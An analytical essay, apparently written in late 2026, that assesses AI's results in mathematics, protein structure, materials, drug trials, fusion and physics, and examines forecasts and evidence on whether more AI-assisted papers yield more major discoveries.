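Amnon Shashua, a computer scientist, says in Globes that no human mathematician would have thought of the tools Claude chose for Valiant's conjecture, though he runs an AI company and has a commercial interest in saying so. Others complain that AI's proofs teach them too little. Bryna Kra, a former president of the American Mathematical Society, says in NewsNowGR that the proofs she has examined "bury the very ideas" they contain, because developers train models to find answers rather than to help people understand them. Geordie Williamson of the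 University of Sydney finds that some AI results teach more than others. Mathematicians quickly learned from the Jacobian counterexample that they had been approaching the problem in the wrong way, while a large advance in August on Hadamard matrices, a type of table made of 1s and −1s, came with no indication of how the AI had found it.

### What the people contributed

For most of the October results, people chose the problems and wrote a single prompt telling the model to produce a full solution even if the problem was "open". The quasi-Riemann proof was one of the few exceptions, and OpenAI says only that it did not come from the standard procedure.

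Alpöge did much more. He had the idea of combining two methods that worked in a simplified case, and he found the setting where they might work for the real problem. Claude then supplied many of the crucial steps, including how long the chain of transformations had to be. Alpöge wrote that near the end it "far outpaced" him. He admits he is not yet an expert in the parts Claude worked out, and that his account of them "might make zero sense". His own timeline begins with a related result that OpenAI published on 6 October and ends with the generalised hypothesis on 16 November.

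An expert with a good strategy therefore still mattered in November, at least for the hardest problem. It's unclear how much, because nobody has published a test of whether the same model would have found the proof without him. People might also have proved the hypothesis without AI fairly soon. Alessandro Maria Masullo had been working alone on a different proof and released a draft of more than 900 pages after Alpöge's announcement, but it still has gaps.

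### How badly the forecasts missed

| Forecast | What has to happen | Prediction | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP experts, 2025 | AI solves a prize problem or substantially helps, and the Clay Institute accepts the solution | 20% by 2030, 60% by 2040 | Two proofs, neither yet accepted |
| Metaculus, June 2026 | AI solves one independently and a journal publishes it | Median of December 2035 | Navier–Stokes may qualify once a journal publishes it |
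| Metaculus, mid-November 2026 | A proof of the Riemann hypothesis | About 2035 | Proved on 20 November |
| Superforecasters, 2026 | Another prize problem solved by the end of the year | 10% | Riemann hypothesis proved |

Under LEAP's own rules, its experts may not have been wrong. The Clay Institute announced the Poincaré prize seven years after publication, according to Mayland. If it took as long over a paper published in 2027, it would announce the prize in 2034, and the correct answer to LEAP's question for 2030 would be "no". The institute's president, Martin Bridson, says in The Week's *What does AI's proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?* that the institute's rules date from before AI and that it has not decided what to do. The 80 percent that experts put on "no" was therefore partly a forecast of whether the institute would award the prize in time.

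This excuse doesn't apply to the forecasts for the Riemann hypothesis. In July, Metaculus users still expected a proof in the 2040s. The superforecasters' 10 percent estimate, reported by Understanding AI, covered only the remaining weeks or months of 2026. Some individuals did better. Matt Schwartz won $200 by betting in December 2024, at even odds, that a proof would arrive by the end of 2026. But among thousands of people making predictions, a few will be right by luck.

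Zvi notes that within a week of the proof, a betting market raised the chance of a solution to the P versus NP problem before 2028 from 5 percent to more than 50. (The prize problem is whether a computer can quickly solve every puzzle whose answer it can quickly check.) He thought that 5 percent had been too low and that the jump was an overreaction. A tenfold jump on one piece of news suggests that forecasters had no good model of how hard these problems are, either before or after the proof.

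### Which kinds of advance have happened

AI has clearly solved famous problems and changed how at least some mathematicians work. According to The Decoder, Abhishek Saha of Queen Mary University of London used GPT-5.5 Pro to do in one day routine work that would once have taken weeks. Francesco Fournier-Facio, who works on group theory, named two problems in an interview, and within days a doctoral student in computational biology sent him an AI solution to one of them.

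Progress has sped up only in mathematics and theoretical computer science, and the speedup may not last in its present form. At the rate of the past six months, AI would solve the rest of djbinder's 100 problems in little more than a year. Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?* argues that good conjectures are limited, and that mathematicians have found new ones by struggling with old ones. If AI cannot pose good new questions, the recent results will be closer to a one-time gain than a lasting increase in the rate of progress. They have not yet led to a change of theory, though one could still emerge as people read the Riemann proof.

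The effect on productivity is also close to zero so far. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson knows of no direct practical use for any of the October results. In *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026), he expects some practical uses to come once people or AI models understand the ideas well enough to apply them. Nothing in mathematics in 2026 therefore contradicts Acemoglu's estimate of 0.66 percent, which concerns cost savings on ordinary tasks.

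### What one miss implies for other sciences

The miss should make people trust similar forecasts less. Suppose, with invented numbers, that before November someone thought there was a 20 percent chance that forecasters systematically underestimated how fast AI would advance in mathematics. Suppose also that a proof that year had a 50 percent chance if they did and a 10 percent chance if their forecasts were sound. Seeing the proof should then raise that person's 20 percent estimate to 56 percent.

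How far the suspicion should extend to biology or materials science depends on why the forecasters were wrong. One reason is that they relied on how long people had taken to solve problems, which is weak evidence about a new kind of solver. Forecasters in every science do this, so their forecasts may be wrong for the same reason. Another reason is that they underestimated how quickly a model improves when a computer can check its answers and each failure costs a few hundred dollars. That advantage also applies to software and some of theoretical physics, but much less to fields where only an experiment can show which idea is right.

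Mayland had already made this distinction in his 2025 forecasts. He was twice as confident as the typical LEAP expert that AI would help solve a prize problem by 2030. But he predicted that self-driving cars would provide 2.2 percent of American ride-hailing trips in 2027, while the median expert predicted 7.3 percent. He compared AI's abilities to a battery that charges quickly and discharges slowly, meaning that they grow faster than they are put to use. Self-driving cars, for example, have to win approval city by city.

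## What AI has changed in laboratory science

Laboratory scientists have no equivalent of Lean, the software that checks mathematical proofs. An AI system can propose a molecule in seconds, but someone still has to make it and measure what it does, and many proposals fail at that point. AI has a longer but more mixed record in the laboratory than in mathematics. Researchers have had about six years to study the effects of AlphaFold, but most of the AI work in biology and medicine announced in 2026 has yet to be tested in a decisive experiment.

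### Protein structure

A protein is a chain of amino acids, and the shape it folds into largely determines what it does. Before AlphaFold, biologists usually found a protein's shape by crystallizing it and firing X-rays at the crystals, or by freezing it and imaging it with an electron microscope. Finding one shape could take months or years, and some proteins never gave a usable result.

AlphaFold 2, which DeepMind presented in 2020, uses evolutionary evidence to predict a protein's structure. It searches databases for related proteins in other species and lines up their sequences. If a change at one position in the chain usually comes with a change at another, the two positions probably touch in the folded protein. A neural network compares the aligned sequences with a table of all pairs of positions and repeatedly refines its estimate of how the pairs are arranged. Another network turns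 the table into three-dimensional coordinates. The program runs the result through both networks several times and attaches a confidence score to each part of the structure.

DeepMind tested AlphaFold in CASP, a competition to predict protein structures that experimenters have worked out but not yet published. AlphaFold's median error for a protein's backbone was 0.96 ångströms (ten-billionths of a metre), against 2.8 for the next best method. A carbon atom is about 1.4 ångströms wide. DeepMind has since released predicted structures for more than 200 million proteins, roughly a thousand times as many as experimenters have worked out.

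Not all of those predictions are usable. AlphaFold 2 gave confident positions for 58 percent of the amino acids in human proteins. Many of the rest belong to stretches of protein with no fixed shape. The predictions were still a large advance, since experiments had covered only 17 percent.

Structural biologists still do experiments. The Innovation Growth Lab, an innovation policy research group, found that scientists who used AlphaFold 2 submitted over 40 percent more new experimental structures. One likely reason is that X-ray data are hard to interpret without a rough starting model, which AlphaFold supplies. The most productive laboratories may also have been the keenest to adopt AlphaFold, so it may not have caused the whole difference. *Quo Vadis?* (Jedlička, 2026) gives the example of Pfs48/45, a protein that the malaria parasite needs to develop inside mosquitoes. The leading experimental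 methods had failed to determine its full structure, but researchers finally obtained it by combining new experiments with an AlphaFold prediction. Vaccine designers can now see which parts of the protein to use.

AlphaFold is not always precise enough for drug design. In 2023, Thomas Terwilliger and colleagues compared its predictions with experimental data and found serious errors in about 10 percent of the parts with the highest confidence scores. AlphaFold also tends to give a single shape for proteins that switch between several, and changing one amino acid hardly changes its prediction, even if that mutation causes a disease. AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, can also model DNA, RNA and small molecules such as drugs. It predicts where a drug would sit on a protein, but not how tightly the drug would bind or whether binding would help a patient.

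AlphaFold's predicted protein structures can be good enough to start a drug project. Jiankun Lyu and colleagues used computers to search huge libraries of molecules for ones that would fit two human receptors, using both AlphaFold's structures and experimental ones. When they made and tested the best candidates, the two kinds of structure gave similar success rates. AlphaFold therefore helps most with proteins that had no experimental structure. Its effect on the supply of new medicines is much harder to find, partly because drug companies already had structures for many of their favourite targets.

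AlphaFold's success also depended on an unusual set of data. Its developers trained it on about 170,000 protein structures that biologists had collected in a public archive over nearly fifty years. At a common estimate of $100,000 per structure, replacing them would cost about $17 billion. Few other fields have so many careful measurements of the same kind of thing, so AlphaFold is a poor guide to how quickly AI can transform a field that has to collect its data first.

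### Predicted crystals

Materials science came closest to having a similar archive, because chemists had recorded tens of thousands of stable crystals. DeepMind's GNoME system generated new candidates from these, for instance by swapping one element for another. A neural network estimated each candidate's energy, and a slower calculation based on quantum mechanics checked the promising ones. The developers then added the results to the training data and repeated the process.

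GNoME classed a crystal as stable if its atoms could not reach a lower energy by rearranging into other known compounds. It found 2.2 million structures that met this standard, and DeepMind described about 380,000 of them as the most stable. Other laboratories had independently made 736 of the structures by the time DeepMind published the list in 2023.

Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri, two materials chemists at the University of California, Santa Barbara, examined the list and found little evidence of compounds that were new, credible and useful all at once. More than 18,000 contained scarce radioactive elements such as promethium, which are impractical for products. Many others were small variations on known crystals.

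The calculations also assume that every atom sits in its own place in a perfect pattern at absolute zero. But chemists make most such materials in furnaces, where atoms of similar elements can swap places at random. A crystal that looks new in the calculations may turn out to be a disordered compound that chemists have known for decades.

The dispute sharpened over the A-Lab, a robotic laboratory at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. Its robots mix powders, heat them and take an X-ray pattern of the product. Software interprets the pattern and, if the recipe failed, chooses another. In 2023 the A-Lab team reported that it had made 41 of 58 target compounds in 17 days. Robert Palgrave, Leslie Schoop and colleagues reanalysed the data and concluded that the laboratory had discovered no new materials. About two-thirds of the supposed successes were probably disordered versions of known compounds,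 which the automatic X-ray analysis had failed to identify.

The A-Lab team answered that it had mainly aimed to show that robots could plan and carry out this kind of work. That reasonably defends the use of robots, but not the claim to have found new materials. The same mistake happened again in 2025. Microsoft made a compound of tantalum, chromium and oxygen to demonstrate MatterGen, its system for designing crystals, and another chemist pointed out that the disordered form had been in the literature since 1972.

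A more encouraging test came from Stefano Martiniani's team at New York University, whose AI system suggests crystals that might be superconductors. According to the Simons Foundation's *Leaders Explore How AI Is Transforming Scientific Discovery*, collaborators made 18 of the suggested compounds that they considered least likely to work, and half of them superconducted. With only 18 trials, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 26 to 74 percent, but even 26 percent would be impressive for such unlikely candidates. How useful the new superconductors are depends on how cold they have to be and how much current they can carry.

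### Self-driving laboratories

A self-driving laboratory connects an AI system to robots that run experiments, and the system uses each result to choose the next experiment. ChemAgents, a robotic chemist built around a language model, searched for catalysts that contain five metals. If each metal can vary in steps of 5 percent, there are 3,876 possible mixtures. Jedlička reports that ChemAgents used data from 100 automated experiments, less than 3 percent of that number, to find the best composition.

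OpenAI ran a larger test with Ginkgo Bioworks, which builds robot-run laboratories. According to Scientific American, the aim was to see whether a GPT model could do science by designing experiments, interpreting the results and trying again. GPT-5 worked on recipes for making proteins without living cells, which is useful but expensive. In February 2026 the companies reported that the robots had tested more than 36,000 mixtures and that the resulting recipe made a standard test protein for 40 percent less than the best earlier recipe. They still had to show that the recipe works as well for other proteins.

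These gains are real, but they come from optimisation, in which people choose the goal and a machine can measure every attempt. Recursion, a drug company whose laboratories run millions of experiments a week, still has to put its drugs through the same clinical trials as other drug companies.

### AI-designed drugs in human trials

The most closely watched of these drugs is rentosertib, which Insilico Medicine developed for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs and usually kills within a few years. Insilico used AI to pick the target, a protein called TNIK, and to design the molecule that blocks it.

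In the phase IIa trial, published in *Nature Medicine* in June 2025, doctors in China gave 71 patients a placebo or one of three doses for 12 weeks. The trial mainly tested safety. Side effects were about as common on the drug as on the placebo, though some patients stopped treatment because of liver problems or diarrhoea. The researchers also measured how much air patients could breathe out after a full breath. This volume rose by an average of 98 millilitres in the 18 patients on the highest dose and fell by an average of 20 millilitres in the 17 on the placebo.

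The difference of about 119 millilitres would matter to patients if it is real. But the groups were so small that the 95 percent range, estimated from the published figures, runs from just below zero to about 245 millilitres. The makers of nintedanib, an older drug for the same disease, needed 1,066 patients and a year to establish a benefit of 94 to 125 millilitres.

The table compares rentosertib with other drugs that owe something to AI.

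| Drug | Disease | What the software did | Furthest result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baricitinib | COVID-19 | Suggested a new use for an arthritis drug | Approved in the United States in 2022 |
| Zasocitinib | Psoriasis | Helped choose the molecule, mainly with physics calculations | Succeeded in phase III in 2025 |
| Rentosertib | Lung fibrosis | Picked the target and designed the molecule | Promising phase IIa trial in 71 patients |
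| REC-4881 | Inherited bowel polyps | Found a new use for an existing compound | In a phase Ib/II trial with no placebo group |
| REC-994 | Malformed blood vessels in the brain | Found a new use for an existing compound | Dropped in 2025 when longer follow-up showed no clear benefit |
| DSP-1181 | Obsessive-compulsive disorder | Helped design the molecule | Dropped after phase I |

Whether an AI drug has reached patients depends on what counts as one. HotNews.ro's *Un mare jucător din AI își adaptează chatbotul* reported in October 2025 that regulators had not yet approved any drug discovered by AI, and that many such drugs had failed in trials. Zasocitinib was then the closest to approval. Its owner, Takeda, announced good phase III results that December and planned to apply. But the drug's designers relied heavily on simulations of how molecules bind, so its approval would be only partly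 a success for AI.

Baricitinib reached patients fastest because it was already an approved drug. The company BenevolentAI used its software to search for approved medicines that might help against COVID-19, and suggested baricitinib in February 2020. American regulators approved that use in May 2022. Doctors already knew the drug's risks and Eli Lilly already manufactured it, so it needed only late-stage trials for the new use. AI may therefore be most likely to help patients within ten years by finding new uses for old drugs, although these can fail too, as REC-994 did.

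The overall success rate of AI-designed drugs is still uncertain. Jayatunga and colleagues found that, in trials completed by the end of 2023, 21 of 24 AI-discovered molecules had passed phase I, well above the usual rate. In phase II, 4 of 10 had passed, compared with a usual rate of about a third, but with only ten drugs the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 12 to 74 percent. These early figures fit the idea that AI is good at designing safe molecules with drug-like properties but is not yet much better at predicting which targets a drug must act on to cure a disease.

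### Neurodegenerative disease

In October 2026 the three leading AI companies all had new scientific results. The blog Noahpinion called them "very minor, preliminary efforts" but saw them as early signs of a golden age. It also described OpenAI's result as a possible breakthrough treatment for neurodegenerative disease, but OpenAI did not propose a treatment.

Researchers at Scripps Research and the company PerturbAI used CRISPR to disrupt 1,947 disease-related genes in the brains of 74 mice, then measured gene activity in more than 7.7 million cells. They released the data in March 2026 in *Genome-scale functional mapping of the mammalian whole brain with in vivo Perturb-seq* (Shi, Korshunova and colleagues, 2026). *PerturbAI emerges from stealth with an atlas full of data* (Orelli, 2026) calls the dataset the largest of its kind from living animals.

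Such an experiment produces far more clues than a team can follow up. OpenAI's *Using thousands of AI agents to uncover new leads in biological data* describes how the company gave this work to thousands of AI agents. Each agent took one gene, looked at how the cells had responded and searched the literature for an explanation. The analysis took 32 minutes. The researchers estimated that a person would need several months to a year, but EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-Rosalind Finds Mouse-Brain Research Leads in 32 Minutes* (2026) notes that they never timed anyone doing it.

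*OpenAI 联合研究机构部署数千个 AI 智能体* (IT之家, 2026) describes a blind comparison in which biologists read 20 pairs of reports, with one report in each pair written by many AI agents and the other by a single agent. They preferred the many-agent version in 75 percent of their assessments and the single-agent version in 16.7 percent, with the rest ties. This is good evidence for dividing up the work, but the biologists did not test the biology, so it is no evidence that the explanations are true.

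One lead concerns DCTN1, a gene linked to Perry syndrome, a rare disease with symptoms like those of Parkinson's. When the researchers disrupted the gene, genes that make cholesterol became more active. The agents connected this with earlier findings that cells make more cholesterol when they cannot transport it properly. Poor cholesterol transport might therefore play a part in the disease. Another lead is that disrupting Tsc2 changed certain neurons in the cerebellum much more than disrupting its partner gene Tsc1 did, although the two genes normally work together.

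Both are hypotheses about mice. To test the cholesterol idea, someone has to track cholesterol inside neurons that lack working DCTN1, then see whether correcting the cholesterol transport keeps the neurons alive. If that experiment takes a year and the analysis would have taken six months by hand, the agents have made the two steps together about 1.5 times as fast.

### Food allergy and muscular dystrophy

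A week later, Anthropic announced work with six drug developers and a programme of its own. The food allergy project, with Divergence Labs, concerns IgE, the antibody that causes most allergic reactions. IgE attaches to immune cells and triggers them when it binds to an allergen such as peanut protein. Standard medication neutralises IgE in the blood, and Divergence wants a drug that also removes it from the cells.

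Claude generated about 35,000 antibody designs in a month. The Tribune's *Anthropic uses Claude to generate 35,000 antibody designs for food allergy treatment* reports that laboratory tests found three that bind IgE and 20 that dislodge it from cells. Three of those 20 seemed to dislodge it better than the standard medication. Divergence must now combine binding and dislodging in a single drug, which would then need tests in animals and people. The result is therefore two or three steps short of what most readers would call progress towards a treatment.

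Some of the other projects have made similar progress. Qazinform's *Anthropic reports early progress in using Claude to accelerate drug development* describes a redesigned piece of genetic code for CAR T-cell therapy, which uses a patient's own immune cells to attack cancer. The new code was about 70 percent shorter than the standard version. In laboratory tests, immune cells that carried it made roughly ten times as many receptors and killed tumour cells more efficiently. At the biotechnology company Enveda, Claude checked 1,061 pages of manufacturing documents, found all 11 problems that human reviewers had found and flagged seven more. This cut the reviewers' time from more than 25 hours to less than three. Of these results, it is probably the easiest for other companies to copy.

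Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* makes the company's strongest claim about AI's skill, that Claude can design proteins that stick to a chosen target as well as leading human experts can, or better. This would be a change of method, since laboratories without such experts could now do the work. But designing such proteins is an early step in making a drug, and AI was already strong at it.

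Anthropic acquired its own programme in July, when it bought Mithril Medicine, a one-person company. Its founder, Cody Tranbarger, had used Claude to coordinate 11 outside laboratories in a search for treatments for two rare muscular dystrophies. One of these diseases weakens the connection between muscle fibres and the tissue around them, and Mithril's antibodies are meant to act as a bridge. At about six weeks of age, seven treated mice had almost twice the grip strength of four untreated ones.

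The mouse experiment was weak. Infobae's *Anthropic entra a la medicina* (2026) reports that the researchers assigned treatment by litter instead of at random. They also tested the treated mice 126 to 161 days after the untreated ones, and moved the colony in between. Differences between the litters or the two periods could explain part of the effect. A randomised repeat with more mice would be fairly cheap and would resolve much of the doubt.

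Mithril's records also show how errors get through when one person supervises so much work. The team reviewed six mistakes by Claude and found that at least three had reached external laboratories in emails that people had edited and sent. One email requested too little material in each tube, but someone caught the mistake before filling began. Two other mistakes, about production data, went unnoticed for more than four days.

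If the research continues to go well, Anthropic expects a first human trial in late 2028 at the earliest. If trials take the usual time, patients could not get the drug before about the end of 2036.

### Google's systems for biology

Google's Co-Scientist, a team of AI agents that propose and criticise hypotheses, has been tested somewhat better. Stanford researchers used it to look for drugs against liver fibrosis, and it suggested vorinostat, an approved cancer drug. Tech Times' *Gemini for Science Launches With Peer-Reviewed Benchmarks* (2026) reports that in organoids, small clumps of lab-grown liver tissue, the drug reduced one disease-related change in how cells package their DNA by 91 percent. Nobody yet knows whether it would reduce scarring in a patient. But like baricitinib, it has already passed safety trials, so finding out could take years less than it would for a new molecule.

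Co-Scientist also proposed a mechanism for how pieces of DNA that can carry antibiotic resistance move between bacteria. A human team had worked separately on the same question and confirmed the mechanism. This is one of the best available tests of an AI hypothesis because the people who produced the evidence were not trying to prove the system right.

The company Gamow Labs has already used a newer model, Gemini 4 Argon, to analyse genetic data from newborns with rare lung diseases. RBC-Ukraine reports that the model found a chromosomal rearrangement (a section of DNA in the wrong place) that ordinary software had missed for years. A diagnosis can matter a great deal to a family even when no treatment exists.

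### Fusion

Google's fusion result is about mathematics. In a fusion reactor, magnetic fields hold a plasma, a gas so hot that electrons have separated from their atomic nuclei. Reactors called stellarators use twisted, ring-shaped fields. Their designers want the plasma's pressure to form smooth layers nested inside one another. In 1967 the physicist Harold Grad conjectured that the equations they use have smooth solutions with such layers only for especially symmetric shapes, such as a perfect ring. If he was right, the equations would have no exact, smooth solutions of this kind for the shapes the designers want to build.

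Gómez-Serrano, Liehr and Taylor disproved Grad's conjecture in September (*Counterexamples to Grad's conjecture*, 2026). They set up the problem and wrote a detailed plan for the proof, then used several models from OpenAI and Anthropic to fill in the technical details and write a version that Lean could check. Their solutions would not suit a reactor, because the magnetic field vanishes along the centre of the ring.

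Later that month the physicist Matt Landreman found much simpler examples, with help from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra Pro. Landreman (2026), in *Analytic toroidal 3D MHD equilibria and steady Euler flows with invariant surfaces*, starts from a perfectly symmetric ring in which a point moving along any field line behaves like a weight on three springs, one for each direction in space:

x″ = −x,  y″ = −y,  z″ = −4z

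Each equation contains only one coordinate, so Landreman could stretch the field by a factor of √(1 + ε) in the *x* direction and shrink it by √(1 − ε) in the *y* direction, and all three would still hold. The equations guarantee that magnetic forces can balance the pressure, so the stretched field is also a solution, but it no longer has the symmetry of a perfect ring. Its centre line still looks like a circle from above but now rises and falls twice on each trip round. Verifying this family of solutions takes about a page, while the September proof by Gómez-Serrano and colleagues is well over 100 pages long.

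Google's contribution followed in October. Each of Landreman's solutions looks the same after certain half-turns, a property called stellarator symmetry. In *Analytic non-axisymmetric 3D MHD equilibria without stellarator symmetry*, Issan, Citrin and colleagues (2026), including Landreman, broke this symmetry by adding a parameter to each family of solutions. TechRadar's *AI just found new solutions for magnetic fields in fusion reactors* reports that agents running Gemini 4 Argon found promising candidates within hours, which the researchers then checked. The article's headline credits Gemini with shattering Grad's conjecture, but other people and other companies' models had done that a month earlier.

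The practical use is to test software. Engineers design stellarators with programs that calculate magnetic fields approximately, and they can now compare the output with exact answers. This may catch errors, but it does not bring a fusion power station much closer. Slow simulation seems to be the bigger bottleneck. Steven Cowley, who directs the Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory, said at the Simons Foundation's meeting that simulating one configuration can take three months on one of the world's fastest supercomputers, and that his laboratory hopes to use AI to shorten that.

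### Physics results with an AI idea at the centre

The extension of Landreman's solutions is one of the few results in physics where AI seems to have found the main step. Another concerns gluons, the particles that hold atomic nuclei together. Physicists had generally assumed that one type of gluon interaction never happens. Alfredo Guevara and colleagues found special conditions in which it can happen and worked out the first few cases by hand. GPT-5.2 Pro simplified their long expressions and guessed a formula for any number of gluons, which another OpenAI model then proved. The AI supplied the general answer to a question the physicists had asked, much as Claude did in parts of the Riemann proof.

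Noahpinion mentions a more ambitious result, an OpenAI proof that the Standard Model, the accepted theory of particles and forces, could be mathematically well defined. Human theorists had been unable to show this. The proof counts as solving a hard problem rather than as a theory change, because it gives an existing theory a firmer mathematical basis without replacing it.

DeepMind's work on quantum computers is also closer to mathematics than to laboratory physics. Teams of Gemini 4 agents looked for ways to run known quantum algorithms with fewer computing resources, and had to prove each improvement in Lean. Infobae's *Google usó agentes de IA para abaratar hasta 11,8 veces un cálculo* (2026) reports that they cut the resources needed for one fusion simulation by a factor of 11.8. The simulation now needs 4,338 error-corrected quantum bits instead of 5,650, so most of the reduction must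 have come from using fewer operations. No existing quantum computer can run it, and the first error-corrected machines probably won't be able to either.

### Methods, discoveries and untested ideas

The table sorts the main results by what they have achieved so far.

| Result | Status in late 2026 | What would test it next |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold | Change of method across biology | Whether drug projects that use it fail less often |
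| Self-driving laboratories | Change of method in a few places | Whether other laboratories adopt the recipes they find |
| GNoME's crystals | Mostly untested predictions | Making them and measuring a useful property |
| Martiniani's superconductors | Discoveries of unknown value | The temperatures and currents at which they work |
| Rentosertib | Promising but unproven drug | A trial with hundreds of patients |
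| DCTN1 and cholesterol | Hypothesis | Experiments on neurons |
| Food allergy antibodies | Parts of a possible drug | Combining them, then animal tests |
| Muscular dystrophy antibodies | Weak evidence in mice | A randomised repeat |
| Counterexamples to Grad's conjecture | Mathematical discovery | Whether they expose errors in design software |

AlphaFold is the only one of these systems that has changed the daily work of a whole field, and it is also the oldest. Its age may partly explain this, since a method released in 2026 has had little time to spread. But GNoME has been public for three years and has had a much smaller effect. Biologists could use AlphaFold's predicted structures immediately, while chemists still have to work out how to make the crystals GNoME predicts.

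The AI discovery whose consequences are hardest to predict may be one that Claude made in a DNA database. Banyan Hill's *AI Just Discovered Something We Didn’t Know Existed* describes how Anthropic set nearly 1,000 agents to search for unusual systems around reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. After 21 hours, one agent had found an enzyme beside a long series of repeated DNA sequences. Anthropic's scientists confirmed that the repeats produce short pieces of RNA, as they do in CRISPR, but nobody knows what the system is for.

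Japanese researchers reported CRISPR in 1987 as an unexplained pattern of repeats. Biologists showed in 2007 that it protects bacteria from viruses, and turned it into a gene-editing tool in 2012. Regulators approved the first treatment based on it in 2023. If the new system proved just as useful and every step went three times as fast, the first patients would receive a treatment in 2038.

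## Whether more research output brings more major discoveries

AI saves scientists time, and many of them use that time to do more research. People who expect this to speed up major discoveries usually assume, without saying so, that the mix and quality of research will stay the same as its quantity grows. If AI doubled the number of papers but halved the share that contained a major discovery, the number of major discoveries would not change.

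Drug research gives some reason to doubt that more research output brings more major discoveries. For decades, companies have been getting better at designing molecules by computer and at screening large numbers of them automatically. Yet the inflation-adjusted cost of each newly approved drug has roughly doubled every nine years (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2026, *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery*).

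### What 41 million papers show

The best-known study of the question is *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024), which *Nature* published in 2026. It covers 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology.

Hao and colleagues trained the language model BERT to recognise from titles and abstracts which papers used AI. Experts then labelled 1,320 papers, with three experts to each paper. The model scored 0.875 against those labels, where 1 would mean that it found every AI paper and flagged no others. It classed 310,957 papers, or 0.75 percent of the total, as using AI. Many of these used older techniques for sorting data or recognising images, not chatbots, and the method misses scientists who used AI without mentioning it.

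Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers a year as those who did not, and received 4.8 times as many citations. Junior scientists who used it first led a project after an average of 7.3 years, compared with 8.7 years for those who did not.

The results for science as a whole were less encouraging, because papers that used AI covered a narrower range of subjects than other papers. Hao and colleagues used software to place each paper in a mathematical space where papers on similar subjects lie close together. They drew 1,000 AI papers at random, measured the distance from the centre of the group to its farthest member, and did the same for 1,000 other papers. After 1,000 repetitions, the typical distance was 4.6 percent shorter for the AI papers. The main reason seems to be that AI works best where data are plentiful, so its users gather in the same areas.

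Hao and colleagues also measured how often papers that cite the same study cite each other, which they call "follow-on engagement." Ten such papers form 45 pairs, so if citations link 9 of those pairs, follow-on engagement is 20 percent. It was 22 percent lower for AI studies, or about 7 linked pairs instead of 9 in this example. They interpret this as a sign that researchers concentrate on a popular result without building on one another's work.

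The 4.6 percent figure compares groups of equal size, so it doesn't mean that science now covers 4.6 percent fewer topics. AI papers are also too small a share of the total to have had that effect. If AI is the reason its users write more papers, their combined work might even cover more topics than it would have without AI.

### Cause or selection

The threefold gap doesn't show that AI makes a scientist three times as productive. Scientists with more money, larger teams or better data may have adopted AI first. The comparison is also biased because anyone who has published an AI paper counts as an AI user. Suppose every paper had the same 0.75 percent chance of using AI. A scientist with two papers would have a 1.5 percent chance of counting as a user, and one with 40 papers would have a 26 percent chance. Prolific scientists would be overrepresented among AI users even if AI had no effect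 on anyone's output.

Hao and colleagues repeated the comparison among scientists whose early careers looked similar, and the AI users still did better. This removes some of the bias, but careers that start alike can diverge for many reasons, and they acknowledge that they cannot fully establish causation. Whether AI caused the narrowing of topics is equally uncertain. AI reduces exploration only if it draws scientists away from topics they would otherwise have studied, and some of these scientists would have chosen the data-rich topics anyway.

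Other large studies disagree about whether AI papers are better. *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (Ding, Lawson and Shapira, 2026) scored more than a million papers for creativity, defined as novelty combined with later citations. AI papers were 5.5 to 10.2 percentage points more likely than others to rank in the top tenth. Papers that applied an existing AI tool did best at combining old ideas in unusual ways, while papers that adapted AI to a particular problem were more likely to introduce new terms.

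Castro-Torres, Giner-Miguelez and Crosas (2026) examined 227 million works in *When AI Meets Science*, and their findings were less favorable than those of Ding and colleagues. They found that AI research was concentrated in a few topics and that, in most fields, journals had retracted it more often than other research. It also received more citations, which they call unwarranted. If scientists cite AI papers partly because AI is fashionable, some of the "creativity" that Ding and colleagues measured also reflects fashion.

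Most of this evidence also concerns weaker AI than scientists have now. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes models by the economist Joshua Gans in which moderately capable AI makes familiar work easier and so encourages small advances, while only very capable AI leads scientists towards more novel research. If he is right, more capable AI could reverse the narrowing. Hao and colleagues also left out mathematics and computer science, where AI has since had its clearest successes.

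### Too many papers to read

arXiv is the world's largest server for preprints, which are papers that researchers release before peer review. It received 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. The first doubling took eight years and the second took two. Xataka's *El mayor repositorio científico del mundo ha colapsado tras recibir 40.000 pre-prints* (2026) puts the number of volunteers who check submissions at 150 to 300, so each had to deal with about 135 to 270 papers that month.

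On 1 October arXiv limited each person to two submissions a month, with no more than three active at once. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, calls the limit a "stopgap" while arXiv improves its moderation. Gault (2026) reports in 404 Media that arXiv has seen more thin papers, more single studies split into several papers, and more dense text written by AI. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, said that a fairly small share of authors take up much of the moderators' time, and that good papers can wait days or weeks as a result.

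arXiv's limit on submissions per author has not reduced total submissions so far. The server received a record 42,152 in October, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). If a few heavy submitters had caused most of the growth, the total would probably have fallen. Either many people are now writing more, or the heavy submitters are getting co-authors to submit for them.

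The biologist Prachee Avasthi (2026) objects that the amount of science entering the record now depends on how much spare time arXiv's volunteers have. She argues that researchers with AI tools can go from a question to a result in days, and that their work is still human science. She is right that arXiv's limit on submissions treats a productive laboratory and a spammer alike. But lifting it would mostly move the backlog from moderators to readers, who also can't read four times as many papers as they did in 2016.

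### The argument that AI could slow science

*Could AI slow science?*, published in July 2025 by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, is the best-known case for pessimism. It starts from what they call the production-progress paradox. The number of papers published each year rose about 500-fold between 1900 and 2015, while progress, on the measures they consider, stayed constant or slowed. One of those measures is the disputed disruption index. Another is a survey in which scientists rated later Nobel-winning discoveries about as important as earlier ones, over the period from the 1910s to the 1980s.

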